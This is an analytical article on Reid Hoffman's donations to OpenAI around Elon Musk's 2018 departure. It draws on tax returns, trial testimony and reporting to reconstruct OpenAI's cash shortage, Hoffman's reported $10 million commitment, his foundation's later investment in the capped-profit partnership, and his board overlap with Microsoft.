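# Reid Hoffman's donations to OpenAI after Elon Musk's 2018 exit

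## OpenAI's finances before and after Musk left

Reid Hoffman, an investor and co-founder of LinkedIn, was one of the first donors to OpenAI, the AI company that later made ChatGPT. OpenAI began in December 2015 as a charity, OpenAI, Inc., and depended almost entirely on donations for its first three years. Its biggest early backer, Elon Musk, stopped his regular payments in 2017 and left the board in February 2018. Hoffman increased his own giving around that time. His foundation later invested in the capped-profit company that OpenAI announced in 2019, which limited investors' returns to a fixed multiple of their investment. How much Hoffman's money mattered depends first on how short of cash OpenAI was and when the shortage began.

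### The $1 billion pledge

OpenAI (2015) named nine donors in its launch announcement of 11 December 2015: Musk, Hoffman, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman, Jessica Livingston, Peter Thiel, Amazon Web Services, the technology firm Infosys and YC Research. The founders wrote that the donors had together committed $1 billion, but that OpenAI expected to spend only "a tiny fraction" of it in the next few years. They did not say how much each donor had committed or when the money would be paid. Fortune (2015) reported the launch the same day but wrote of "the $1 billion donated", as if the donors had already paid the full amount.

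The $1 billion figure seems to have been Musk's idea. In a post responding to Musk's first lawsuit, OpenAI (2024) quoted an email in which he told his co-founders that their planned $100 million would sound "hopeless". He wanted them to announce $1 billion and offered to cover whatever other donors did not provide. In a court filing a year later, OpenAI (2025) described the whole $1 billion as Musk's own pledge. OpenAI was arguing its side of the case, and the 2015 announcement had credited the commitment to the group. Musk partly accepted OpenAI's description when he testified in 2026: "I did say that I would commit up to a billion dollars, yes" (The Verge, 2026). No comparable figure has come out for Hoffman's share of the pledge, if he had a specific share.

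OpenAI received far less. American charities report their total contributions on a yearly tax return, Form 990, though the public copy normally leaves out donors' names. The figures below, in millions of dollars, come from the OpenAI charity's returns, collected on ProPublica's page *Openai Inc*.

| Year | Contributions | Expenses | Net assets at year's end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 13.8 | 11.2 | 2.6 |
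| 2017 | 33.2 | 28.7 | 7.1 |
| 2018 | 49.9 | 51.5 | 2.2 |
| 2019 | 33.6 | 3.3 | 30.8 |
| 2020 | 2.7 | 13.0 | 21.3 |
| 2021 | 0.003 | 1.4 | 19.9 |

Contributions over the six years totaled about $133.2 million, or 13% of the pledge. This is consistent with OpenAI's 2024 count of less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors.

OpenAI had told the public from the start that it would need little of the pledged money soon. After 2019 it could also raise capital from investors through the new company, which took over most of the staff and their pay. Donations to the charity then nearly stopped, totaling about $3,000 in 2021. The missing $867 million was therefore not simply a broken promise by all nine donors. The relevant years for Hoffman's role are 2017 and 2018, when OpenAI's costs were growing and it depended entirely on donors to cover them.

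### Musk's payments stopped before he left

Most of the detail about those two years came from Musk's second lawsuit, filed in 2024, in which he accused Altman and Brockman of enriching themselves by turning a charity into a business. The case went to trial in Oakland, California, in April 2026. Tabios (2026) reported the outcome the following month in *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*.

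The Verge's *Live updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s court battle* reports that Musk testified he had given OpenAI $5 million a quarter and paid $3 million a year in rent for its main office. At that rate, his cash gifts would have come to $20 million a year, compared with OpenAI's total spending of $28.7 million in 2017. He cannot have given that much every quarter in 2016, because OpenAI received only $13.8 million from all its donors that year.

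The payments stopped during the founders' talks in August and September 2017 about setting up a for-profit arm. Musk wanted control of it and the others refused. In an email that OpenAI quoted in its 2025 filing, he wrote, "I will no longer fund OpenAI until you have made a firm commitment" to remain a nonprofit. According to AIChief's *We are now hearing about the pause in quarterly donations*, another email shown at trial came from Jared Birchall, who managed Musk's money. Birchall wrote that a payment had been ready to go out when he learned that "the funding would be on pause until they came to terms".

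The two sides disagree about why Musk stopped the quarterly gifts. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) paraphrases OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, as telling the jury that Musk had used his promised funding to bully the other founders and had "pulled the plug" on the gifts during the discussions. Bloomberg's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* reports that Musk said he had "lost confidence" in OpenAI's leadership. There is much less room for dispute about the timing, because Birchall's email came from Musk's side and supports OpenAI's allegation.

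Early in February 2018 Musk was still urging the others to attach OpenAI to Tesla, his car company, and they declined. On 20 February OpenAI (2018) announced that Musk would leave the board, explaining that Tesla's growing interest in AI might create a conflict of interest, and added that he would "continue to donate and advise the organization". In the same post, OpenAI welcomed six new donors, including Gabe Newell, who runs the games company Valve, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and said that Hoffman was "significantly increasing his contribution". OpenAI's tax return dates Musk's resignation to 21 February.

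That announcement did not mention that Musk's quarterly gifts had already been on hold for several months. Semafor's *The secret history of Elon Musk, Sam Altman, and OpenAI* (2023), which drew on eight people familiar with events, reported that the payments stopped after he left. The trial evidence shows that this order is wrong for the quarterly donations. The gap in OpenAI's funding opened in 2017, while Musk was still a director. OpenAI's 2024 post also places Hoffman's help in that period, describing it directly after Musk's withholding of funds and before Musk's exit.

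Musk did continue to donate to some extent after he left. He testified that the rent payments went on for "some period of time", possibly through 2020, and that he gave more than $10 million after receiving assurances that OpenAI would stay a nonprofit. OpenAI acknowledged in its 2025 filing that he "facilitated a few more contributions" after leaving. Three years of rent at $3 million a year would make up most of the $10 million, which may reconcile the two accounts. The rent payments were a real gift, but OpenAI could not use them to pay researchers or buy compute, the processing power needed to train AI models.

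### From $100 million to $38 million

Semafor also reported that Musk had contributed $100 million by the time he left, and Musk gave the same figure on Twitter that month. That figure cannot be right, because all of OpenAI's donors together gave $47.0 million in 2016 and 2017. Large gifts in the last weeks of 2015 could not make up the difference, because the charity's net assets at the end of 2016 exactly equalled that year's surplus, so it had carried nothing over from 2015.

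The Tribune's *Musk never donated 100 mn to ChatGPT developer OpenAI* recounts that Musk himself lowered the $100 million figure within a couple of months, telling CNBC that it was "on the order of $50 million". The article mainly covered an investigation by the news site TechCrunch, which could trace only $15 million. In 2024, OpenAI put the amount at $45 million at most. Both the questions and the answers at the trial used the figure of $38 million. Robertson (2026), who covered the hearings for The Verge, noted that Musk's deposition indicated he had been mistaken about the $100 million. On the stand, Musk maintained that $38 million "was a lot of money".

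The lower figure, $38 million, is the one to use, but it combines Musk's quarterly donations with the rent, according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. If Musk paid the rent for four years, that would account for $12 million and leave about $26 million in cash, or roughly five quarterly payments. Even the full $38 million is only about 29% of the money recorded in OpenAI's tax returns through 2021. Musk was the largest single backer in the early period, but other people supplied most of the money.

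### How little cash there was

Altman testified on 12 May 2026 that after Musk suspended his donations, "we were kind of running the org on a shoestring" with "an extremely short runway of cash", meaning that OpenAI had little time before its money ran out. The Verge's *Musk suspended his quarterly donations in 2017* (2026) reported both remarks, and The Mendocino Voice (2026) also reported the one about the runway. Altman told the jury that Musk "had abandoned us" and had put the company "in a very difficult place", according to Euronews (2026). He had an interest in describing the damage as severe, since OpenAI's defence rested partly on the claim that Musk had abandoned it.

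OpenAI's accounts support what he said about its cash. Siviq's *Openai Foundation Fka Openai Inc* reproduces the full 2018 return, including the balance sheet for the first day of that year, when OpenAI held $6.8 million in cash and savings. That would have covered less than three months at its 2017 spending rate of about $2.4 million a month, or about seven weeks at the rate it reached in 2018.

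The same balance sheet shows that OpenAI owed $3.0 million to one or more of its own officers, directors or key employees at the start of 2018. The loan made up nine-tenths of the charity's liabilities and was no longer listed by December. OpenAI did not have to name the lender on the balance sheet. The loan is another sign of strain, because charities seldom borrow from insiders when donations are arriving on schedule.

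The rest of the return is harder to reconcile with "shoestring". OpenAI spent $51.5 million in 2018, 80% more than in 2017. Pay and benefits made up $15.4 million of that, less than Musk's quarterly gifts would have brought in over a full year. Rent, legal fees, travel and the other itemised costs came to about $5 million, and most of the remaining $31 million or so was probably spent on compute. OpenAI was growing fast on very thin reserves, so a missed payment was more dangerous to it than it would have been to a charity with steady costs.

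OpenAI set out to raise $100 million for 2018. Its tax return shows that it raised $49,917,797. Altman testified that he and Brockman had raised this money from charitable donors, and that it was far less than the hundreds of millions, and eventually billions, they thought the mission required.

OpenAI's 2018 contributions included $20 million pledged in 2017, according to *Schedule O*, the page of explanations attached to its tax return. OpenAI counted the money for tax purposes when it arrived, but its audited accounts had already counted it the year before. New giving in 2018 was therefore just under $30 million, less than a third of the $100 million goal if that goal referred to new commitments. The pledge also means that OpenAI's position in January 2018 was slightly better than its cash balance suggested. It had enough cash for seven weeks to three months, but another $20 million was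 on the way. The return does not include the donor's name or the month the money arrived.

By December 2018 OpenAI's cash had recovered to $18.9 million, but its debts had grown faster, from $3.4 million to $23.8 million. That total included $15.3 million of deferred revenue, which is money OpenAI had received but could not yet count as income. Its net assets, what would remain after paying its debts, had fallen to $2.2 million.

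### Who paid in 2018

The Verge's report of the testimony listed the major donors: the Aphorism Foundation, Hoffman's private foundation; Fidelity Charitable; Gabe Newell; the Good Ventures Foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz; Amazon Web Services; and Alameda Research, the trading firm of Sam Bankman-Fried, who later founded the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX. The report gave no amounts, and nothing suggests that it listed the donors in order of donation size. Fidelity Charitable mostly passes on money from its clients' accounts, so the original donor could be almost anyone. Of the others, only Hoffman and Amazon were also among the nine donors of 2015.

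Good Ventures' grant is a useful comparison because it is public. In March 2017 Open Philanthropy (2017), which advised Moskovitz's foundation, recommended $30 million for OpenAI in three yearly payments of $10 million. Good Ventures' *OpenAI — General Support* (2017) records the same amount and schedule. The two payments due after 2017 total $20 million, the same sum as the pledge from an unnamed donor in OpenAI's return. This match is weak evidence that the pledge was Good Ventures' money, because the two payments were due a year apart and OpenAI received the full pledge in 2018.

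The grant provided half as much each year as Musk's quarterly gifts would have, and it came with explicit conditions. Open Philanthropy's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board and shared oversight of its safety and governance work. Open Philanthropy wrote that it expected most of the benefit to come from this partnership rather than from the money. It was also comfortable with the size of its share because OpenAI had other "significant sources of revenue", but funding from the largest of these stopped within about six months.

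## What Hoffman gave and what the records show

The best available figure for Hoffman's extra contribution is $10 million, from *How OpenAI lost Musk and took aim at “something magical”* (Rivlin, 2025), an extract from the journalist Gary Rivlin's book *AI Valley*. OpenAI announced in February 2018 that Hoffman was giving more and described his help again in 2024, but gave no amount either time. The tax figures are consistent with a $10 million gift but do not prove that he made one.

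### Rivlin's account

According to Rivlin, Altman made a "panicky" call to Hoffman in 2018. OpenAI's research was floundering, but the bigger problem was Musk, who complained that OpenAI had fallen hopelessly behind Google. A large payment he was due to make was in doubt. Musk offered to take over, Altman refused, and Musk left. Altman worried about how to cover salaries and other expenses. "Elon is cutting off his support," he told Hoffman. "What do we do?" Hoffman committed to "investing another $10 million" and promised to do what he could to help OpenAI raise more.

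Rivlin does not name a source for the conversation. Hoffman is a likely one, because Rivlin quotes him about a later investment in OpenAI. Both Hoffman and Altman would have had reason to remember the call as a rescue.

The wording is also imprecise. Hoffman "committed" the money, which is not the same as paying it. "Another" implies that he had given before, but it could mean a second $10 million or $10 million on top of a smaller sum. "Investing" is a strange word for giving money to a charity.

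Semafor's article of 24 March 2023 had already reported much of the surrounding story, including Musk's complaint about Google and his failed bid for control, but not the part about Hoffman. It named him only as one of the wealthy backers of the 2015 launch. It reported that the loss of Musk's money left OpenAI unable to pay for training AI models on supercomputers, then described the new technology and the capped-profit company without mentioning any replacement donor.

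Semafor's *Reid Hoffman was privately unhappy about leaving OpenAI’s board* (November 2023) covers Altman's request that Hoffman give up his board seat because of his ties to a competing AI company. It does not mention Hoffman's donations either. Neither article supports the claim that Hoffman paid OpenAI's costs after Musk left, which comes from OpenAI and Rivlin.

### When Hoffman stepped in

OpenAI's announcement of 20 February 2018 is the earliest of these sources, and it is good evidence that the increase was real because OpenAI published it six years before Musk first sued. OpenAI mentioned Hoffman separately from its new donors, which is consistent with Rivlin's use of the word "another".

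OpenAI said at the time that it was "broadening our base of funders" for a new phase in which it would spend more on staff and compute. It did not mention a shortage of money, but it had good reason not to when announcing the departure of its biggest backer.

OpenAI gave a different explanation in a March 2024 post. After describing how Musk withheld funding, it wrote that "Reid Hoffman bridged the gap to cover salaries and operations." Altman, Brockman and three other co-founders signed the post. They were answering Musk's lawsuit and had an interest in showing that OpenAI had survived without his money. The two explanations are compatible, since Hoffman's money could have replaced Musk's missed payments and also helped to pay for a larger staff.

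The dates are harder to reconcile. The 2024 post says Hoffman helped in the middle of the talks with Musk about a for-profit company. OpenAI said in a December 2024 timeline that it rejected Musk's terms in September 2017. Rivlin places the call in 2018 and says Hoffman made his promise after Musk had walked away.

If Rivlin is right, and if the promise is the increase that OpenAI announced on February 20, Hoffman must have made it within about three weeks, because Musk was still urging a merger with Tesla in early February.

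Two explanations are plausible. Hoffman may have made one commitment, whose date the people involved later remembered differently. Or he may have helped twice, first during the 2017 talks and again with the $10 million in 2018, which would bring his total support during the shortage to more than $10 million.

OpenAI's 2017 income of $33.2 million gives a rough limit on what Hoffman could have paid that year. If Good Ventures paid its first $10 million on schedule, and Musk made two quarterly payments of $5 million before he stopped, about $13 million came from everyone else, including Hoffman. That amount would be smaller if OpenAI counted any rent from Musk as a donation. Hoffman could have paid a full $10 million in 2017 only if the remaining donors gave at most about $3 million in total.

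He therefore more likely paid most or all of it in 2018. The Verge reported that the donor list from the trial named his foundation as a major donor that year, which also suggests this.

### Tracing a gift through tax returns

A private foundation's gift to a charity should appear in both organizations' tax returns. The public copy of the charity's Form 990 usually omits the donor's name. The foundation must list each grant by recipient and amount on its own return, the IRS's *Form 990-PF* (2018), which separates grants already paid from those approved for later payment. An entry for OpenAI in the Aphorism Foundation's list would show how much the foundation gave.

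This method works only for money that passed through the foundation. If Hoffman paid OpenAI personally, no public return would link the payment to him. He could also have used a donor-advised fund, an account at a charity that passes on the donor's money at the donor's suggestion. The charity would then appear as the giver. Fidelity Charitable runs such accounts, but no evidence connects its 2018 gift to Hoffman.

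InfluenceWatch, a website that profiles donors and their political giving, summarized the foundation's 2018 return. It named five grants:

| Recipient | Amount |
|---|---|
| Crisis Text Line | $10,000,000 |
| Obama Foundation | $8,334,000 |
| New America Foundation | $3,250,000 |
| Integrity First for America | $1,000,000 |
| Democracy Works | $250,000 |

InfluenceWatch describes the grant to Crisis Text Line, a suicide prevention service, as the largest of the year. Elsewhere on the same page, it says the largest went to the Obama Foundation, but its own figures contradict this. If the largest grant was $10 million, Hoffman's foundation made no single listed grant to OpenAI above that amount in 2018.

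A grant of exactly $10 million would have tied for the foundation's largest that year, but InfluenceWatch does not mention a tie. This is a slight reason to doubt that the foundation paid OpenAI the whole sum in one grant that year. It could have split the money into smaller payments, or Hoffman could have given part of it another way.

OpenAI's absence from the five grants means little, because they total $22.8 million and InfluenceWatch puts the foundation's 2018 expenses at $56.0 million. Some of the remaining $33 million or so was spent on running costs. InfluenceWatch also pays particular attention to grants to causes it considers left-leaning, so an AI laboratory would not have been an obvious choice to list.

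The full list of grants is in the return, which readers can download from ProPublica's *Aphorism Foundation* page. An entry for OpenAI would show how much the foundation paid, but not whether Hoffman also gave in other ways.

The foundation's yearly totals show that it was giving away much more when OpenAI needed money. Siviq's copy of its 2019 return lists its "qualifying distributions," the amounts that count toward the minimum a private foundation must spend on charitable purposes. These rose from $23.4 million in 2016 to $69.6 million in 2017 and $111.0 million in 2018. The foundation paid $18.1 million in grants in 2019.

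The 2018 total is almost twice the expenses that InfluenceWatch reports for that year. Qualifying distributions can include charitable investments and money set aside for future projects, which may explain some of the difference. There is no basis for attributing any of the difference to OpenAI.

The same return shows that the foundation often promised money before paying it. At the start of 2019 it owed $30.4 million in grants, and by the end of the year it still owed $16.6 million. If Hoffman made his $10 million commitment through the foundation, some of the money may have reached OpenAI after 2018.

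OpenAI's own return does not identify his gift either. Siviq's copy lists a single donation of publicly traded shares for 2018, worth $5,005,426. Wealthy Americans often give shares to avoid tax on the gain, so Hoffman could have been the donor, but so could several others on the list. An unnamed donor pledged $20 million in 2017, but that is twice the amount in Rivlin's account, and nothing links the pledge to Hoffman.

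### How long $10 million would have lasted

How long $10 million would have lasted depends on whether OpenAI was spending at its 2017 or 2018 rate, and on whether the money had to cover compute. The last two rows below use the 2018 figures for pay and other itemized costs, and leave out the money that probably went mostly to compute.

| Costs covered | Cost per month | How long $10 million would last |
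|---|---|---|
| All spending, 2017 | $2.4 million | 4.2 months |
| All spending, 2018 | $4.3 million | 2.3 months |
| Pay and benefits only, 2018 | $1.3 million | 7.8 months |
| Pay and other itemized costs, 2018 | $1.7 million | 5.8 months |

If "operations" meant ordinary office costs, OpenAI's phrase "salaries and operations" is closest to the last row. On that reading, Hoffman's $10 million could have kept the staff working for almost six months. It would have run out much sooner if it also had to pay for their experiments.

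The $10 million also equals two of Musk's quarterly payments. He had missed at least two by the time OpenAI announced his departure, so a gift of that size would have filled most or all of the gap up to then. It would have covered only half of a full year of his payments.

If OpenAI received all of the $10 million in 2018, Hoffman provided about 20% of what it raised that year, or about a third excluding the $20 million pledged in 2017.

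The money would have mattered most at the start of 2018, when OpenAI had enough cash for about seven weeks at its average rate of spending that year. Another $10 million would have extended this to almost four months, giving Altman and Brockman until late April to find more. Both periods would probably have been somewhat longer in practice, since OpenAI was growing and likely spent less in January than in December.

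By the end of the year OpenAI depended less on this one gift. If it had received $10 million less and spent the same, it would still have had about $8.9 million in cash in December, more than it had in January, but its debts would have exceeded its assets by about $7.8 million. Altman would probably have had to cut spending, borrow or find another donor, but OpenAI would not necessarily have closed.

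The $10 million was a small sum for Hoffman. It was about 1.2% of his foundation's net assets, which were $823.5 million at the end of 2017, according to ProPublica. The foundation could have paid for all of OpenAI's 2018 spending with about 6% of its assets.

### Gift or investment

It is unclear from Rivlin's word "investing" what Hoffman got in return. In early 2018 OpenAI was a charity and had no shares to sell. It did not announce OpenAI LP, the company it set up to take investors' money, until March 2019. Unless Hoffman had a private agreement about a future stake, money he paid in 2018 was a donation.

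Other evidence supports this reading. OpenAI called the money a "contribution" in 2018, and the trial evidence included his foundation among that year's donors. Rivlin also treats the later investment as separate, saying that Hoffman led OpenAI's "first commercial round" by writing "another big check". Investors often talk about "investing" in charities they support, and Rivlin may have used the word that way.

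Part of a $10 million commitment made in 2018 could still have become an investment. If Hoffman had not paid the full amount by the time OpenAI LP began taking money, he could have paid the rest by buying a stake.

OpenAI held $15.3 million of deferred revenue at the end of 2018. The return does not identify who paid it or on what terms, so the figure is not evidence about Hoffman. It does show that OpenAI had not recorded everything it received that year as a completed donation.

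The foundation's 2019 return values its stake in OpenAI LP at $14.6 million. Adding Hoffman's reported $10 million commitment gives $24.6 million, but that isn't a reliable estimate of his total support. It counts some of the money twice if part of the $10 million went into the stake, and it mixes a promised sum with the market value of an investment, which may differ from what the foundation paid. The $10 million is best treated as a reported commitment, probably a gift that OpenAI received mostly in 2018.

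## From donor to investor in the capped-profit company

Hoffman's foundation was one of the first investors in OpenAI LP, the partnership that OpenAI announced on 11 March 2019. Unlike a donor, an investor could make up to 100 times what it put in, but had to accept that OpenAI's mission came before any profit.

### How OpenAI LP worked

A limited partnership has a general partner, which runs it, and limited partners, who share in the profits but normally have little say in management. Here the general partner was OpenAI GP LLC, and the limited partners were investors and employees. OpenAI's *Related Organizations and Unrelated Partnerships* (2022), part of the charity's tax return for 2021, shows that the charity owned OpenAI GP LLC outright. The charity's board therefore controlled the partnership, however much money investors put in.

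OpenAI (2019) wrote that it negotiated the profit cap with each limited partner in advance. The cap for first-round investors was 100 times their investment, and OpenAI expected to set lower multiples in later rounds. Any returns above the cap belonged to the charity.

An investor who put in $10 million could therefore receive at most $1 billion. If the stake earned $3 billion, the investor would keep $1 billion and the charity would receive the other $2 billion. If it earned $400 million, the investor would keep all of it. The cap would help the charity only if OpenAI became extraordinarily successful. Rivlin remarks that only a venture capitalist could think of it as a cap.

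Investors also took on an unusual risk. Rivlin reports that their funding agreement began with a warning that the principles in OpenAI's charter "take precedence over any obligation to generate a profit". For example, OpenAI said in its announcement that it was willing to merge with another organization that shared its values, even if investors then received less or nothing, to avoid a race that would make safety harder to prioritize. It also hoped to work out how to earn a return "only once we've created safe AGI" (artificial general intelligence, or AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work).

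In its 2021 tax return, the OpenAI charity likewise said that the partnership agreement put charitable purposes ahead of maximizing profits for the other participants. It acknowledged that it had no written policy on joint ventures, and relied instead on those terms and on its control of the general partner.

The capped-profit arrangement ended on 28 October 2025, when the business became a public benefit corporation, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. Such a company must pursue a stated mission and consider interests besides those of its shareholders. Investors' returns are no longer capped.

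### Hoffman leads the first round

In March 2019, OpenAI named Hoffman's charitable foundation and Khosla Ventures, Vinod Khosla's venture capital firm, among its investors. It did not say how much they had invested or call either the lead investor. Four months later, Kahn (2019) reported in *How OpenAI, Founded to Keep Powerful A.I. Out of Corporate Hands* that both had taken part in the initial round.

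The claim that Hoffman led the round at Altman's request comes from Rivlin. Hoffman told Rivlin that Altman wanted his help because "they didn't have a business plan, or a product plan" or the other things investors usually expect. Hoffman described the investment as a bet that OpenAI could "do something magical with AI".

Hoffman said this after OpenAI had become one of the world's best-known companies and an early bet on it looked wise, but OpenAI's 2019 announcement supports his description of the risk. The company said it was concentrating on new technology rather than commercial products, and it had put off deciding how investors would make money.

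Khosla remembers the investment similarly. News reports put his firm's stake at $50 million. Fortune (2026) reports that this was twice as large as any initial investment Khosla Ventures had made before. Khosla said it was the only time in 20 years that he had sent his investors a letter apologizing for a deal.

It is odd that Hoffman was the lead investor if Khosla put in $50 million, because the Aphorism Foundation's stake was worth only $14.6 million at the end of 2019. A lead investor often puts in the most money but does not have to. The lead usually negotiates the terms and commits early, which gives others the confidence to follow. Hoffman's explanation fits this role, since a company without a business plan needed a well-known investor to vouch for it. He may also have invested outside the foundation, though there is no evidence that he did. Neither Rivlin nor OpenAI explains why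 the apparently smaller investor was the lead.

In its 2025 court filing, OpenAI wrote that it had also offered Musk equity in the new company and that he had declined. On the day of the announcement, Musk asked Altman to make clear that he had "no financial interest in the for-profit arm of OpenAI".

### The SummerSafe holding

Siviq's copy of the foundation's 2019 tax return lists the stake as "SummerSafe (FKA OpenAI)", at $14,635,685. The foundation seems to have reversed the names. FKA means "formerly known as", but the partnership began as SummerSafe, L.P., according to Musk's complaint, which HackerNoon republished.

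The stake made up 1.8% of the foundation's assets. The foundation recorded the stake at market value, not cost, and that value could reflect a $10 million investment that had grown by 46% or a $15 million investment that had lost 2%. The tax return does not show which of these, if either, is right.

#### The "controlled entity" label

The foundation also named OpenAI LP in a list of "controlled entities" attached to the return. In tax law, a foundation generally controls a partnership if it owns more than half of the capital or the rights to profits. The label does not show that Hoffman controlled OpenAI, for several reasons:

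- The charity ran the partnership through OpenAI GP LLC. Even an investor with most of the capital would not have had that power.
- By the end of 2019 Khosla had reportedly invested more than three times the value of the foundation's stake, and Microsoft had invested $1 billion. The foundation is very unlikely to have owned more than half.
- The foundation stated in the same list that it had no excess business holding in OpenAI LP. The law generally limits a private foundation and its insiders to a combined 20% of a business, so this answer is hard to reconcile with majority ownership.

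The foundation's list contains at least one mistake. It shows the tax number that OpenAI gives for the partnership beside a different investment, Neoteny 3 Co-Investment I. The foundation may have listed OpenAI LP as a precaution or by mistake.

#### When the foundation bought the stake

According to OpenAI's 2025 filing, the partnership was formed on 19 September 2018, so the foundation could not have owned part of it before then. OpenAI named the foundation as an investor on 11 March 2019. The foundation must therefore have bought its stake, or at least agreed to buy it, between those dates.

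The list of controlled entities is weak evidence that the foundation bought its stake in 2018. It shows a $19,500 transfer to the Neoteny fund during 2019 but gives no amount for OpenAI LP. If the list is complete, the foundation had already paid for its stake by the start of that year, but the mistaken tax number makes the list less reliable.

If the foundation's 2018 return, available from ProPublica, lists SummerSafe or OpenAI LP among the investments held on 31 December, the foundation bought the stake in the last 15 weeks of that year. Hoffman would then have gone from donor to investor within months of his reported $10 million commitment, before the public knew the partnership existed.

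#### An ordinary investment

Private foundations can make "program-related investments", whose main purpose is charitable rather than financial. They normally report these on the balance sheet under "other assets". The Aphorism Foundation's other assets totaled $435,575 at the end of 2019, far too little to include the OpenAI stake. The foundation listed SummerSafe under "other investments", with its hedge, property and venture capital funds.

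The foundation therefore appears to have treated the stake as an ordinary investment in 2019. This tax classification does not establish Hoffman's motives, since he could have reported the stake this way and still wanted to support OpenAI's mission.

### What a grant and an investment give each side

A foundation must spend roughly 5% of its investment assets on charity each year. Grants count toward this minimum and ordinary investments do not, but the foundation can later sell an investment or collect profits from it, while it does not get grant money back.

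A $10 million donation to OpenAI's charity gave the donor no claim on future profits, while a $10 million investment in the first round could have required OpenAI to pay the investor as much as $1 billion. But OpenAI could ask investors for far larger sums than most donors would give.

Any profit on the SummerSafe stake would go to the Aphorism Foundation, which must use its money for charitable purposes, so Hoffman could not legally keep it. Khosla Ventures had no such restriction, and its profits would go to the firm and the investors in its funds.

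Hoffman still had an interest in how the investment performed. ProPublica lists him as the foundation's president, treasurer and a director, and lists one other officer. A successful investment would give him more money to direct to causes he chose, and it could add to his reputation as an investor. These are weaker incentives than personal profit, but OpenAI had reason to consider them because he also sat on its board.

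### Director of both OpenAI and Microsoft

By July 2019 Hoffman had four roles that bore on OpenAI's future:

| Role | Dates | Interest or duty |
|---|---|---|
| Donor to the OpenAI charity | From its launch in 2015 | No financial return |
| Head of the Aphorism Foundation | Throughout 2018 and 2019 | Value of the foundation's stake |
| Director of the OpenAI charity | By March 2019, possibly from 2017 | OpenAI's mission |
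| Director of Microsoft | From March 2017 | Microsoft and its shareholders |

Sources differ on when Hoffman joined OpenAI's board. Rivlin puts it within a year of Altman's call in 2018. According to Metz and Nylen's Bloomberg coverage, Musk alleged in his lawsuit that Hoffman sat on the boards of both OpenAI and Microsoft from 2017. Musk was on OpenAI's board that year and should have known who else was, but a longer overlap also helped his case. The earliest firm date is 11 March 2019, when OpenAI listed Hoffman among its eight directors.

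OpenAI formed the partnership in September 2018. If Hoffman was already a director by then, he was on the board that approved a company in which his foundation then invested. If he joined later, he may have been an investor first.

#### The voting rules

OpenAI announced two rules for directors with a financial stake in the partnership. Only a minority of the board, at most three of the eight directors, could hold stakes at any one time. Directors with stakes also could not vote on decisions where the interests of investors or employees might conflict with the charity's mission, such as payments to either group.

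OpenAI did not say which directors held stakes, or whether a stake owned by a director's foundation counted. Unless such stakes counted, Hoffman could vote on payments to investors, including a foundation that he ran.

In its 2020 tax return, *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax*, the OpenAI charity reported that four of its eight directors were independent, but did not name them. Altman, Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, worked for OpenAI, and a fourth director, Shivon Zilis, received $200,000 that year. The other four, including Hoffman, received no pay, so OpenAI probably counted him as independent. The form defines independence mainly by pay and business dealings with the organization, and does not test whether a director's foundation had invested in a related company.

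OpenAI also had a general conflict-of-interest policy, which it reported in 2020 required directors to disclose possible conflicts every year. According to *Supplemental Information to Form 990 or 990-EZ*, from OpenAI's 2018 return, the chief operating officer enforced the policy by reminding directors about it annually and answering their questions. That left much of the responsibility for raising a conflict with the directors.

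#### Microsoft's $1 billion

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI LP in July 2019, about 68 times the value of the Aphorism Foundation's stake at the end of that year. OpenAI told Kahn that Microsoft was not part of the first round. Brockman said Microsoft owned a "significant but not majority" share. Its cloud service became OpenAI's preferred source of compute, so OpenAI was likely to pay some of the money back to Microsoft for computing. Microsoft also became OpenAI's preferred partner for selling technology short of AGI.

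OpenAI would not disclose the cap on Microsoft's returns. TechYes' *Highlights musk v altman openai* (2026) puts it at $500 billion, or 500 times the investment. That figure is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's prediction that return multiples would fall after the first round, and it needs a stronger source.

Hoffman owed a duty to both Microsoft and OpenAI, and better terms for one in the deal could be worse for the other. A large new investment could also raise the value of his foundation's stake. OpenAI's announced voting rules covered stakes in the partnership but not seats on other companies' boards, so his Microsoft board seat fell under the general conflict policy. Kahn's report, published the week of the deal, does not mention whether Hoffman abstained at either company.

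Hoffman did not represent Microsoft on OpenAI's board. Brockman told Kahn that Microsoft had the right to a seat on the charity's board but had not used it.

Musk later challenged the overlap in court under the Clayton Act, a US antitrust law that bars one person from serving as a director of two competing companies. Metz and Nylen reported that in January 2025 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission backed part of his argument, telling the court that overlapping directors can harm competition even after they resign.

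According to Hoffman's own filing, as summarized in MLex's *Microsoft defendants advocate in US for dismissal from Musk's OpenAI lawsuit* (2025), the judge dismissed the claim. Hoffman had left OpenAI's board in 2023, and the judge found that Musk lacked standing because the boards did not overlap when he filed the relevant complaint. The ruling did not decide whether Hoffman could lawfully serve on both boards in 2019.

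## Did Hoffman's money shape the 2019 change?

Hoffman's donation probably gave OpenAI more time in 2018. It is much less likely to have caused the change to a capped-profit company, because the founders were already discussing a for-profit in July 2017, before Musk paused his quarterly gifts. Rivlin nevertheless gives Hoffman much of the credit for getting OpenAI through the change. OpenAI attributes the change to the cost of compute. Musk argued in court that OpenAI had no right to turn a charity into a business.

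### The case for Hoffman

"Again, Hoffman proved pivotal," Rivlin writes of the first investment round, implying that the earlier donation was pivotal too. On this view, Hoffman helped OpenAI keep paying its staff when it had only weeks of cash. Rivlin reports that top AI researchers could command $1 million a year or more, so OpenAI might have lost people it could not replace if it had missed payroll. Hoffman then backed a company without a business plan, which made it easier for other investors to follow.

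A March 2019 message from Altman to Musk supports the second half of this argument. FindLaw's *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, the January 2026 ruling that sent much of Musk's case to trial, quotes Altman saying that OpenAI had raised its first round, "led by Reid and Vinod". Altman wrote this years before the lawsuit, and it confirms that Hoffman was a lead investor, equally with Vinod Khosla.

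Khosla makes a similar claim for himself. *'He wanted to be CEO'* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes him as saying that Altman had to look for money elsewhere after Musk tried to take control, and that "there was no other source". Khosla admitted he "wasn't privy" to OpenAI's internal disputes. But his firm reportedly put in $50 million, far more than the value of the Hoffman foundation's stake, so he has at least as good a claim as Hoffman to have been pivotal. The dates on the two investors' agreements would show whether Hoffman committed first.

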